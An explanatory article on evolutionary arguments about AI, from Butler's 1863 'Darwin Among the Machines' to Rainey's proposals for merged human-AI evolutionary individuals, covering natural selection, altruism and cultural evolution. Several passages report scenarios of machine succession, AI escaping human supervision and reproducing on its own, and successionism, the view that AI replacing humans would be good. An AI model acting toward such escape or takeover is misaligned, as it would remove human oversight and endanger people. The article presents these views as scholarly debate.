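# Evolutionary arguments about advanced AI: human evolution, extinction, irrelevance and succession

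## What do evolutionary arguments about AI claim?

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence apply the theory of natural selection, and its extensions to culture and technology, to the future of humans and intelligent machines. They are almost as old as the theory. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and in June 1863 Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand.

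Butler argued that people were building their own successors. He said that machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, had developed far faster than plants or animals ever had. Inventors kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to one day do for machines what intellect does for humans. In the course of ages, he thought, humans would become the inferior race, in the same position relative to machines as horses and dogs are to humans.

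Butler did not think this need be unpleasant. He argued that people on the whole treat their animals kindly, and that machines would have good reason to treat people the same way, since they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that machines already helped to make other machines and that people had every interest in pushing this further. He then called for the destruction of every machine, adding that if his readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, commentators still disagree on whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

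Researchers still study the hope in the letter. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether dependence on humans would make AI beneficial to them. They found that it would, provided that people direct their support to the systems that actually benefit them and AI continues to need that support.

Butler also mixed the questions of what selection would favour, what is inevitable and what would be good, which need separate answers. He called machine supremacy only a question of time, then urged his readers to prevent it. He also described the machines as wiser and calmer than any human, but wanted them destroyed.

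### Four outcomes

Writers in this tradition predict four different things, often without saying which.

One outcome is a changed or merged human lineage. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants that pass on traits, whether a family of organisms or a series of AI models built from one another. Humans continue to have descendants, but AI changes which traits those descendants carry, or humans and AI become so closely bound that they reproduce as one unit. Butler moved towards this view. In a second letter, from 1865, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes at length, he treated tools as extra limbs that had changed the people who used them. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that machines would make people's powers so equal that selection on human bodies would weaken and the body would degenerate.

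Extinction means no humans are left. Human irrelevance means people survive but no longer influence what happens, which is roughly the position of Butler's well-kept horse. Succession means AI takes over from humans as the leading form of intelligence.

These outcomes can overlap. Butler's letter describes succession together with irrelevance, with machines ruling and humans living on, perhaps more comfortably than before. George Eliot, in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), imagined succession with extinction, in which machines that repair and reproduce themselves take over the planet and continue without any consciousness. Extinction without succession is also possible. Butler pointed out that if mankind vanished while machines still needed tending, the machines would be as badly off as humans without their animals, or worse. A merged lineage could gradually become a case of succession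 if the machine part came to do most of the thinking.

Some later writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, hold that succession will happen in any case. Successionism is the further view that succession would be good, or that people should accept it.

### How natural selection works

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how many copies or offspring they leave. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

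- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

While these hold, Lewontin argued, the population will evolve.

Lewontin's own biological example is two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and each starts with a single cell, then after three hours the faster strain has 512 cells and the slower one has 64. The faster strain has grown from half of the population to almost nine-tenths, although no cell has starved or harmed another. Lewontin concluded that natural selection does not require competition for a scarce resource, even though such competition had led Darwin to the idea. An evolutionary argument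 about AI therefore need not assume a fight between humans and machines, though many do.

Selection does not need living things either. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues filled a test tube with the building blocks of RNA, an enzyme that copies RNA, and one RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, one mutant molecule would leave about 1,400 times as many copies as one original molecule after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

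Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants, and it depends on the environment as much as on the variant. The mutant RNA was fitter in one test tube and equally fit in the other.

An evolutionary argument about AI also requires a choice of unit of selection, meaning whatever varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Lewontin's conditions can apply to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations at the same time, and selection at one level can work against selection at another. He noted that fast-dividing cells in a tumour crowd out the normal ones and can kill the body they live in. Some philosophers also distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure through copying. An interactor, such as an animal, is the cohesive whole that meets the environment directly, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's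 *Units and Levels of Selection* takes from the philosopher David Hull. For AI, Lo and Zhao choose lineages of systems that share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Someone who chose the companies that train the systems might get a different prediction.

Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to breeding. A pigeon fancier chooses which birds will mate, while in the wild hunger and predators have a similar effect without anyone choosing. Biologists call breeding artificial selection. For machines, *human-controlled selection* is a clearer name, and *uncontrolled selection* covers cases where variants spread without people choosing which to copy. Butler's machines evolved under human control, since he held that usefulness to man did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. The American botanist Asa Gray, explaining Darwin to magazine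 readers in 1860, used the example of boats, which also evolved under human control. Owners refit old boats, keep the best for each purpose and let the rest go, until one primitive boat has given rise to the skiff and the sloop. Gray called this natural selection, although the boatmen do the selecting.

The distinction matters in the modern debate. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that domestication satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but note that breeders can select for docility and obedience, which a ruthless contest for survival might not reward. They accept that AI systems that escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own could be very dangerous. Whether AI development meets the conditions in more than this minimal sense is disputed.

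Cultural evolution is change in socially learned ideas, skills and institutions through variation, transmission and selection. Lewontin's account allows for it because it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so parents can pass on a craft as well as a gene. But animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, while ideas can also spread between competitors, as when one company borrows from another. Boudry and Friederich observe that heavy borrowing mixes lines of descent, and that natural selection then explains less of what happens.

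Lewontin's conditions are a rough test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts that philosophers have found populations that evolve without meeting them and others that meet them but don't evolve. Showing that AI systems vary, spread at different rates and inherit traits would be a first step, but it would not establish which traits will spread or how fast.

### Why helping is costly, and when it evolves anyway

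Many of the darker predictions about AI rest on a claim about selfishness. In biology, behaviour is selfish if it helps an entity spread at others' expense, and altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness while raising another's, whatever the motive. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a predator warns its companions but draws attention to itself. A monkey that stays silent hears the others' warnings without taking the risk, so other things being equal, it leaves more offspring, and calling should disappear.

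The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives a numerical example of how selfishness can displace altruism. When two altruists meet, each gains 11 units of fitness. When two selfish organisms meet, each gains 5. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism gains 20 and the altruist gains nothing. If half the population is altruistic and organisms pair at random, altruists average 5.5 units and selfish organisms average 12.5. Selfishness therefore spreads until no altruists remain, and each organism then gains 5 units instead of the 11 it would gain in a population of altruists.

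The result changes if individuals tend to meet others of their own type. When altruists meet only altruists and the selfish meet only the selfish, altruists get 11 and the selfish get 5, so altruism spreads. With these payoffs and equal numbers of each type, altruism spreads if more than about 77% of each type's partners are of its own type.

In nature the usual reason for such a match is family. Relatives share genes, so a gene that causes its bearer to help relatives often helps copies of itself. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when the trade is worth making. Helping can spread if

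*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient (both in expected offspring), and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene through a common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for full cousins it is 1/8. Take an act that costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three. Between siblings, 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours helping. Between cousins, 1/8 × 3 is 0.375, and it does not. Hamilton later stressed that kinship is only one way to satisfy the rule. What the evolution of altruism requires is that help should go disproportionately to others who carry the same trait.

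Kinship cannot explain why one species helps another, but cooperation between species is common where both gain. Biologists often call this mutualism. It evolves easily when the helpful act itself gives the helper a net benefit, because then the helper has nothing to gain by cheating.

Reciprocity may support helping even when the helper is immediately worse off. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that an organism can benefit from helping another that will return the favour. If helping loses it 1 unit of fitness and the returned favour gains it 3, it benefits on average whenever the chance of return is above one in three. The partners have to meet repeatedly and be able to recognise and refuse those that take help without giving any. Vampire bats seem to meet these requirements. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry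 members of their group, more readily for those that have recently shared with them. On coral reefs, a large fish under attack will wait for the small fish cleaning its mouth to get out before it flees, apparently because it will want cleaning again. There are few clear cases outside humans, probably because few animals meet the requirements.

Butler hoped that machines would treat people well because they needed them, but this reason would disappear once the machines no longer did. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whose argument Boudry and Friederich try to rebut, doubts that the conditions for cooperation would hold for AI systems superior to humans in every kind of thinking.

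### Three meanings of "descent"

People who call AI humanity's child or heir are claiming a kind of descent, which can mean several things. It can mean genetic ancestry. It can mean cultural inheritance, as when Butler in 1865 called his contemporaries the children of the plough, the spade and the ship. Or it can mean only that humans made the thing, and Butler's 1863 claim that people were creating their successors requires only this sense.

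An AI system that humans build and train on human writing inherits a great deal from human culture but no human genes. Family affection in animals owes much to shared genes. The genetic relatedness between a person and an AI system is zero, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect an artificial "child" to look after its parents. Cultural inheritance might pass on human habits of care, but this would need evidence.

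Being made by humans is an even weaker form of descent, since a steam engine need not resemble the engineer who built it. Machines begin to have heredity when one serves as the pattern for the next. In a talk at Cambridge around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would probably stay active longest. He called the new machines descendants, and they descended from the original machine rather than from its human maker.

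### Evolution has no goal

Butler described nature as a series in which the vegetable kingdom had developed from the mineral, the animal had followed the vegetable, and a mechanical kingdom was now arriving. According to Boudry and Friederich, many early predictions about machines and some recent ones share his assumption that selection drives life towards ever greater perfection, which would make intelligent machines the next stage.

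Lewontin's conditions contain no such direction. Selection acts on existing variants in their current environment, and a change in that environment can cancel an advantage, as it did for the resistant RNA. Sometimes selection keeps a population stable. Darwin studied plants whose flowers come in two forms. He thought the two forms helped the plants cross with one another, and his theory explained why both persist. Butler had noticed that progress in machines need not mean an increase in every respect, since the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

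The word "fitter" adds to the confusion. Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to 1864, sounds like praise, but in biology fitness refers to leaving descendants. The selfish organisms in the payoff example are fitter than the altruists at every step, yet once they take over, each has less than half of what the altruists would have had. If AI systems one day spread at the expense of humans, that would show that they were fitter in those conditions, but not that the conditions were unavoidable or that the result was an improvement.

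Butler imagined machines that were powerful and also free of jealousy, avarice and shame. He could explain their power, because people want powerful machines and keep building them, but he gave no reason why they would also be virtuous. A mill owner choosing between two steam engines would not have considered virtue.

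## Is AI changing how humans evolve?

In *Erewhon*, Butler worried that machines would weaken natural selection on human bodies. The same question about AI applies to both genetic and cultural evolution. Genetic evolution works only through births and deaths, while cultural evolution happens whenever people learn from one another. There is some evidence that AI has changed what people know and do. The evidence for genetic change is much weaker, and the arithmetic of selection gives a reason not to expect genetic change yet.

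### How fast can selection change people?

The breeder's equation predicts how far the average of a trait will move in one generation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the trait's average in a whole generation and its average among those who become parents, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes, the part that children reliably inherit. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from the parents' generation to the children's.

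If a trait has a heritability of 0.4 and parents average 0.1 standard deviations above the mean of their generation, the next generation's average rises by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies. For men's height it is about 7 centimetres, so a trait that varied as much would shift by less than 3 millimetres per generation. At that rate, the average would take 25 generations to move by one standard deviation, or 700 years with 28 years to a generation.

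To produce a differential of 0.1, the lowest 4 or 5 per cent of people would have to have no children while everyone else had equal numbers. The pressure would also have to act in the same direction throughout. It is hard to think of a habit of mind that has helped people raise more children in every generation of the past seven hundred years, a period that began before Gutenberg's press.

Stronger selection would work faster. If the top 38 per cent of people had all the children, parents would average a full standard deviation above the mean, and the 700 years would shrink to 70. But demographers would notice selection of that strength in birth records long before it transformed the population. ChatGPT, which brought chatbots to a mass public, came out in late 2022, about a seventh of a generation ago. AI may make people more forgetful or more solitary within a few decades, but it would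 have to do so mainly through learning and habit.

### Routes to genetic change

In *Smaller brains?*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks (2024) summarises his paper in The Quarterly Review of Biology for general readers. He starts with the domestication of dogs. When grey wolves began to hang around humans about 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the more reactive ones. Genes for skittishness and aggression became rarer, though nobody had set out to breed a dog. Brooks suggests that AI could also select among people inadvertently, by changing the conditions in which they live and have children.

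Brooks argues that writing and shared knowledge relieved individuals of some of the work of remembering, and that human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as a result. If AI takes over more of that work, brains might shrink further, and smaller heads would make birth safer for mother and child. Of the ways Brooks suggests AI could affect human evolution, this is the only one for which he points to a change that has already happened. That change is weak support, because even if brains did shrink while people were learning to write things down, the timing alone would not show that writing was the cause.

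For people to lose an ability they no longer need, selection also has to favour those who have less of it. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, suggests that it might, because a large brain consumes energy and a large head is dangerous at birth. But the paper also warns that the change could take thousands of generations, because gene variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, meaning that they affect only people with two copies. If a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population, only one person in 10,000 has two copies of it. Even if those people had 10 per cent more children than everyone else, the variant would need about 500 generations to rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Ordinary differences in brain size come from many genes with small effects, so the breeder's equation is probably a better guide, but it still gives a timescale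 of centuries.

AI companions could also affect human evolution. Brooks uses the term "artificial intimacy" for technologies that imitate friendship and romance, and observes that people treat a virtual friend as if it had feelings. He imagines descendants who are warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or who feel less lonely without human company. For either change to be genetic, people with that disposition would need to have more children than others. If AI companions led their keenest users to have fewer children, selection would slowly make the population less drawn to artificial intimacy.

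A dating algorithm can change who has children with whom, and so which combinations of genes the children receive, but it changes how common a gene is overall only if some people end up with more children than others. The mechanism is clear, but evidence that AI is changing partner choice or fertility is missing. Brooks's summary gives no figures on whether people who use AI companions form fewer couples or have fewer children.

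Brooks does apply the test to attention. Some mutualisms between species have turned into parasitism, and he thinks social media platforms have changed in the same way. They began as a useful way to keep in touch, but many users now lose sleep and time with other people because of them. He suggests, again without measurements, that if this affects who survives and reproduces, people might evolve a stronger ability to ignore posts meant to enrage them.

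Brooks acknowledges that this is speculative. According to SciTechDaily, he concludes in his paper that AI's genetic effects are likely to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and on cultural evolution.

### How AI enters cultural evolution

People can pass on what they learn long before they have children. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two speeds by dividing the breeder's equation by the generation time, G:

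ΔZ = h² × S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time. For genes, they put G at one to two decades, which would shorten the 700 years to between 250 and 500. For culture, G is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which they note can be just seconds. If people passed on a habit one month after learning it, with heritability and selection unchanged, a shift of one standard deviation would take 25 months.

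The other two terms can differ as well. In culture, heritability means how much of the variation between people comes from what they learned from others, and teachers can keep it high by correcting their pupils' mistakes. Choosing to copy the most successful people raises S, though learning from many people at once lowers it. Waring and Wood offer the equation as a rough guide, and nobody could give its terms precise values for something like a religion or a dialect.

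*Machine Culture*, a 2023 article by Brinkmann, Baumann and other researchers in cultural evolution and computer science, argues that AI is altering the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once. It defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. It illustrates the three processes with changes in European culture between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China was a new variant, the printing press was a new means of transmission, and the Renaissance taste for classical art was a new basis for selection.

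AI adds variation by recombining what people have already made. DALL·E, an early image generator, could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado. AI also changes transmission, because a chatbot can pass on the knowledge and biases of millions of writers whom its user will never meet. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed or an online shop, mostly affect selection, because they influence which songs and opinions people encounter and therefore copy. Some also suggest whom to follow or date, which changes who learns from whom.

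People also select among machines. They keep the applications they like and abandon others. They rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that models may learn from text that other models wrote. They conjecture that selection of machine-made content could then become the main driver of cultural evolution, which would raise the question of how much influence people kept. They call such possibilities tentative.

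### What have people learned from machines?

The game of Go is the best-documented case. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play its thirty-seventh move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. The program had first learned by imitating a large database of human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and still surpassed it.

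Researchers later used an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero to score the moves of professional Go players. Brinkmann and colleagues recount that the quality of human decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly soon after AlphaGo's victory. Some of the rise could be imitation, since a program similar to AlphaGo would naturally rate copied moves highly. But the professionals also began to play moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's own innovations. The comparison is between periods, with no group of professionals who lacked access to the programs, so it cannot rule out other causes. Even so, a jump at that moment, after more than six decades of little improvement, is hard to explain without AlphaGo.

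Go is a favourable case for learning from AI because professionals study full time and the board shows who won. The effect was less lasting in a controlled experiment in 2022. *Sample Project*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how participants were able to imitate an algorithm's solutions that were unintuitive but better than their own. Later participants, who learned from other people, did not adopt the better strategy, and it died out.

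*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) addresses that failure with another transmission experiment and a computer simulation. It proposes that a machine's discovery will last in a human population only if people can learn and teach it without much difficulty and can see that it works. When these conditions held, participants understood the machine's strategies and preserved them. This would explain why AlphaGo's ideas survived among professionals while the better strategy in the 2022 experiment did not. It also suggests that much of what AI discovers will have little effect on human culture, because people will use the answer without learning how to reach it.

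Language is harder to study because speakers change it without meaning to, and some words become fashionable with no help from a machine. *Technohybridism* (2026), a conceptual paper, treats machine-written text as one more influence on language and asks how researchers could separate the changes it causes from ordinary drift. Counting the words that chatbots use unusually often would not be enough, because some may already have been spreading. A convincing study would need to show that, after chatbots arrived, these words spread faster in unscripted speech than similar words did, and spread most among the heaviest chatbot users.

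The same problem of cause arises with cultural diversity. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that these models are most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, which might make culture more uniform. *The sterile society*, a theoretical paper, goes further. It describes AI tools as driving a selection process in which the posts and prompts that succeed in one round become the material for the next, until people have more to read than ever but it all looks alike.

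Whether AI makes people's choices more uniform depends on how a system treats the less common option. Suppose 60 per cent of people use one phrase and 40 per cent use another, and in each round a random fifth of them adopt whatever a chatbot suggests. If the chatbot always suggests the more common phrase, the rarer one falls from 40 per cent to 32 per cent in the first round and to about 4 per cent after ten. If it suggests each phrase as often as people already use it, the proportions stay the same on average. Farrell and colleagues think that designers could do better than this by having models with different perspectives debate one another. The prediction of uniformity is plausible for feeds and chatbots that favour what is already popular, but it is supported here only by argument. In Go, which is the clearest measured case, human play became more novel after contact with a machine.

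### Is culture overtaking genes?

Waring and Wood argue that human evolution has already been redirected because culture changes faster than genes. In *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the University of Maine's 2025 announcement of their paper's publication in BioScience, Waring said that human evolution "seems to be changing gears".

Waring and Wood's preprint describes three stages in their theory. In the first, genes limit how much culture people can acquire, and selection favours brains that can learn more of it. In the second, genes and culture evolve together. People who kept dairy animals, for example, evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. In the third, which they call cultural preemption, people solve a problem through culture before selection on genes can respond. Someone who cannot digest milk today buys lactase pills or drinks something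 else, so a gene that would once have been a disadvantage no longer is.

They also propose two measures of how far the process has gone. One is the share of inherited influence on people's traits that comes from culture:

T = C / (C + G)

C is the share of variation between people that culture explains, and G is now the share that genes explain. If culture explained 30 per cent of the variation in some trait and genes explained 50 per cent, T would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 0.375. The other measure is how much of the variation in fitness lies between groups, as when people in a country with good hospitals leave more surviving children than people elsewhere. Both measures start near 0 and would approach 1 if the transition were complete. Waring and Wood think that humans have recently entered the last stage and are still far from its end. They support this with examples instead of calculated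 values, and accept that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in human traits.

The theory does not depend on AI, but it is directly relevant to how AI could affect human genes. Brooks suggests that reliance on machines could lead to smaller brains, partly because smaller heads make birth safer. Waring and Wood point out that caesarean sections have already relaxed selection against difficult births. Where surgeons are available, this weakens one of the pressures towards smaller brains. Many of AI's benefits might also relax selection. For example, if navigation systems help people with a poor sense of direction as much as everyone else, selection stops acting against that trait, and no particular trait evolves in response. The likely result is that genetic variants that would once have been harmful gradually accumulate and people become more dependent on the technology.

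Deliberate choice of genes could be an exception. Waring and Wood note that people still rarely screen embryos or edit human genes, but expect both to become more common as the techniques improve and get cheaper. By choosing their children's genes, parents could create a much larger selection differential than AI companions or social media are likely to.

Critics mostly attack another of Waring and Wood's claims, that culture is causing a transition in individuality, an evolutionary change in which formerly separate units come to reproduce and be selected as one. Single cells went through such a transition when they formed multicellular bodies. Waring and Wood argue that human groups are becoming the new individuals because organised groups tend to defeat unorganised ones, even when their own members suffer. Early farmers, for example, had worse health than their ancestors, yet agricultural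 states spread over most of the world.

In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) responds to Waring and Wood by arguing that societies do not reproduce. A body makes new bodies, and its cells no longer reproduce independently. Human societies seldom produce offspring societies in a comparable way, and nearly everyone in them can still have children. He allows that human history may contain other kinds of major transitions.

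He builds on *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), by the biologist Daniel McShea. McShea holds that selection can work through reproduction, growth or persistence, but that only selection through reproduction builds the complex adaptations of a true individual. A patch of aspen can beat its rivals by growing over a hillside, and the spread of agricultural states looks more like that than like an animal having young. McShea also observes that human groups overlap too much for selection to act on them as separate things, since one person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a school board whose memberships only partly overlap.

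McShea also does not see in humans the loss of parts that happens when organisms merge into a larger one, as when the bacteria that became mitochondria lost many of their genes. He counts lost parts, not lost volume, so a brain that shrank because people could rely on society's records would not by itself qualify, though it might look like a step in that direction. His paper predates the 2025 version of the theory and explicitly leaves aside the possibility of a transition that is under way but incomplete, which is what Waring and Wood propose.

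These objections don't affect the claim about speed. People can clearly respond to a new disease or a new machine sooner through culture than through genes, whether or not their societies are becoming individuals. The claim that groups are replacing people as the units of selection is much weaker, and any forecast that relied on it would be too. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* mentions a separate proposal in which the new unit would combine humans and AI.

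### A cultural technology or a new population?

The arguments so far treat AI as something that changes human culture, and Farrell and colleagues think this is right. They compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

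In this picture, human ideas evolve, and AI is part of the medium in which they vary and spread. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels write instead about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules or deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports their view that such systems might become dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence.

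The two camps disagree less directly than they seem to. Farrell and his co-authors argue mainly that large models are not agents, because they cannot perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals as people do. That argument describes the systems of early 2025, and developers have since given models more room to act on their own. But agency is not one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tube evolved without having goals. Even if large models are not agents, they could still form an evolving population if they met Lewontin's conditions.

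The argument from human culture also has a gap, because Farrell and colleagues are writing about models that summarise what people have produced. The clearest evidence of a machine adding something new to culture comes from Go, where AlphaGo Zero developed its strategies without learning from human games. Language models rely far more on human work, but developers also train them with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. The more a system learns this way, the less the comparison with print or prices applies to it.

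Both descriptions can be true at once. Brinkmann and colleagues treat machines both as makers of culture and as cultural products that people compare, modify and eventually abandon. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), which reviews both lines of work, predicts that AI will introduce new evolutionary dynamics into culture as well as speeding up existing ones.

How people describe AI matters most for what they should do about it. Farrell and colleagues recall that societies tempered earlier cultural technologies with institutions, such as editors and libel law for print, and that people had to fight for these institutions and keep revising them. Such institutions govern how people use a medium. If AI systems are also an evolving population, someone would also need to track which systems get copied and who or what decides that.

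## Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Waring and Wood argue that culture is turning human groups into new individuals. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers this very unlikely because societies do not reproduce. He thinks a person and an AI system are much more likely to become one unit. His argument draws on how earlier individuals formed, especially the complex cell.

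### What counts as a transition?

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced the growth of life's complexity to a small number of events. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes formed the complex cell, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Such events often changed how living things store and pass on information, and the two biologists argued that one of them also produced humans.

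Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that also create a new unit of selection. A honeybee colony is such a unit. Colonies differ from one another and produce daughter colonies, which resemble their parents because the bees descend from a single queen. Language changed how people pass on information, but it did not turn societies into such units. AI could likewise cause a major transition in the 1995 sense without creating anything new that reproduces.

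Biologists call a transition in individuality fraternal if the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian if they come from separate lineages. "Egalitarian" refers only to ancestry, so the partners may still end up with very unequal power. Relatives already share genes, so the main puzzle in a fraternal transition is how the group comes to reproduce. The puzzle in an egalitarian transition is how unrelated partners that can already reproduce separately come to reproduce together.

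### How two microbes became one cell

According to Nautilus, simple cells existed for at least a billion years before complex ones. The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi have a nucleus, which holds most of their DNA, and mitochondria, which supply energy. In 1967 Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria descend from a bacterium that another cell had swallowed without digesting. Twelve journals had rejected her paper, as Chitayat recounts in *Mitochondria Are Alive*. Gene comparisons have since confirmed this origin, and they also show that the nucleus came from a relative of the archaea, microbes that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life.

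The early steps are less certain. In a separate viewpoint article, Rainey (2023) suggests that the two microbes began in a loose association and then evolved against each other for a long time. At some point they became dependent on each other. Partners become dependent when they divide up the functions that both need to survive, and *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that they then typically lose the ability to live alone.

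Two species can depend on each other without forming one individual. Many flowers and insects need each other, but they reproduce separately. The microbes began to reproduce together after one came to live inside the other. When the host divided, its daughter cells inherited the bacteria, and bacteria that killed their host died too. Selection could then act on the pair.

Conflict remained possible, because mitochondria still multiply inside the cell. A variant that copied itself faster while producing less energy could crowd out the others and harm the cell. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which limits the damage because a harmful variant stays in its own family line and tends to disappear when that line does badly. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the variant could enter a new line at every mating. Nejad Kourki lists other ways of aligning the parts of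 an individual, such as policing and starting each generation from a single cell.

The bacterium's descendants eventually lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. They can no longer live outside the cell.

### Rainey's argument

It is hard to explain how a whole begins to reproduce. Reproduction is complicated enough to look like a product of natural selection, but selection cannot act on wholes until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can make wholes reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond in which microbes get enough oxygen only by growing in mats around reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. When a mat grows too heavy and collapses, a cell from another mat can drift over and start a new one in its place. The mats therefore vary, multiply and resemble their parents, although the cells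 have not evolved any ability to form a body.

Rainey's laboratory has tested part of this idea. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent protein and looked yellow when mixed. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 wells furthest from yellow and used each remaining well to start two new ones with about 100 cells each. In a comparison group they chose the wells at random. After 35 rounds, the communities selected for colour had stayed yellow, while green cells had taken over every well in the comparison group because they grew slightly faster.

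So selection among groups can outweigh selection within them, but this required an outside agent to eliminate half of the groups every two days. The experiment did not show red and green cells becoming dependent on each other. Rainey expects that they would if the selection continued, based on mathematical models.

For humans, the scaffold would be a law or a custom. Rainey imagines a state that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. The devices cannot reproduce, but this copying would serve the same function. Each child would inherit a parent's genes along with an AI system shaped by that parent's life, and selection could act on the two together. He points out that parents already hand down phones with their applications and data. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable".

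One objection is that the same reasoning would apply to a hammer, which affects its owner's survival and can be passed from parent to child. Rainey replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, shifted their focus from personal devices to AI spread throughout society. They describe a diffuse system that does not replicate but advises people and coordinates their actions. They argue that growing interdependence could lead humans and such AI to function as one individual. This proposal is harder to reconcile with the theory than the 2023 version because it is no longer clear what would have offspring.

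Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) takes up that difficulty. It also changes the comparison with the cell, because the two microbes came from separate lineages, whereas humans made AI. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component and later absorbs it into its own system of reproduction. Most novelties that arise within a lineage don't lead to this. A duplicated gene stays an ordinary part of the organism, and language stays dependent on its speakers. In rare cases the new component escapes, as with some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that have become infectious and now evolve as independent lineages at their hosts' expense. The nearest thing to an absorbed component comes from laboratory microbes, in which mutant cells that at first exploited a group came to seed new groups.

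The 2026 paper is also more cautious. It sets out what a merger would require, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the paper does not predict one.

### Three ways to join humans and AI

One of the three arrangements described in Rainey's 2026 paper is persistent AI, which developers retrain and update but which has no offspring. He thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such systems could still change human evolution. Suppose a national AI system advised everyone on work, health and marriage, and people who worked well with it had more children. Any heritable traits that helped people work well with it would become more common. But human births would not produce new AI systems, so there would be no population of human–AI units, each descended from an earlier one, for selection to act on. The AI would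 be like a harsh climate, which affects who has children but is not part of the organism that reproduces.

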